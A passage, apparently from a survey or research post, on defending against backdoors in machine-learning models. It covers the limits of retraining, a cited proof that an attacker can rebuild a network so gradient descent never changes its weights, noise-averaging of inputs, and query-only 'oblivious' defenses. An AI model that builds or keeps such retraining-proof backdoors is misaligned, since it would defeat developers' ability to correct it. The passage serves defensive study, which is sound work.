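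The same reasoning probably applies to an altered loss that only adds labelled examples, but not to one that acts directly on the weights. It also depends on the defender already having examples of the trigger, and finding them is often the hardest part of an audit.

Further training isn't a dependable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights, although a developer might notice that training had no effect. They also suggest averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This can cancel a trigger that changes the input only slightly, but more noise makes the answers less accurate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user who can only query a model can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor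 without detecting it. The guarantees depend on how the correct answers are structured, so they apply only to some tasks.
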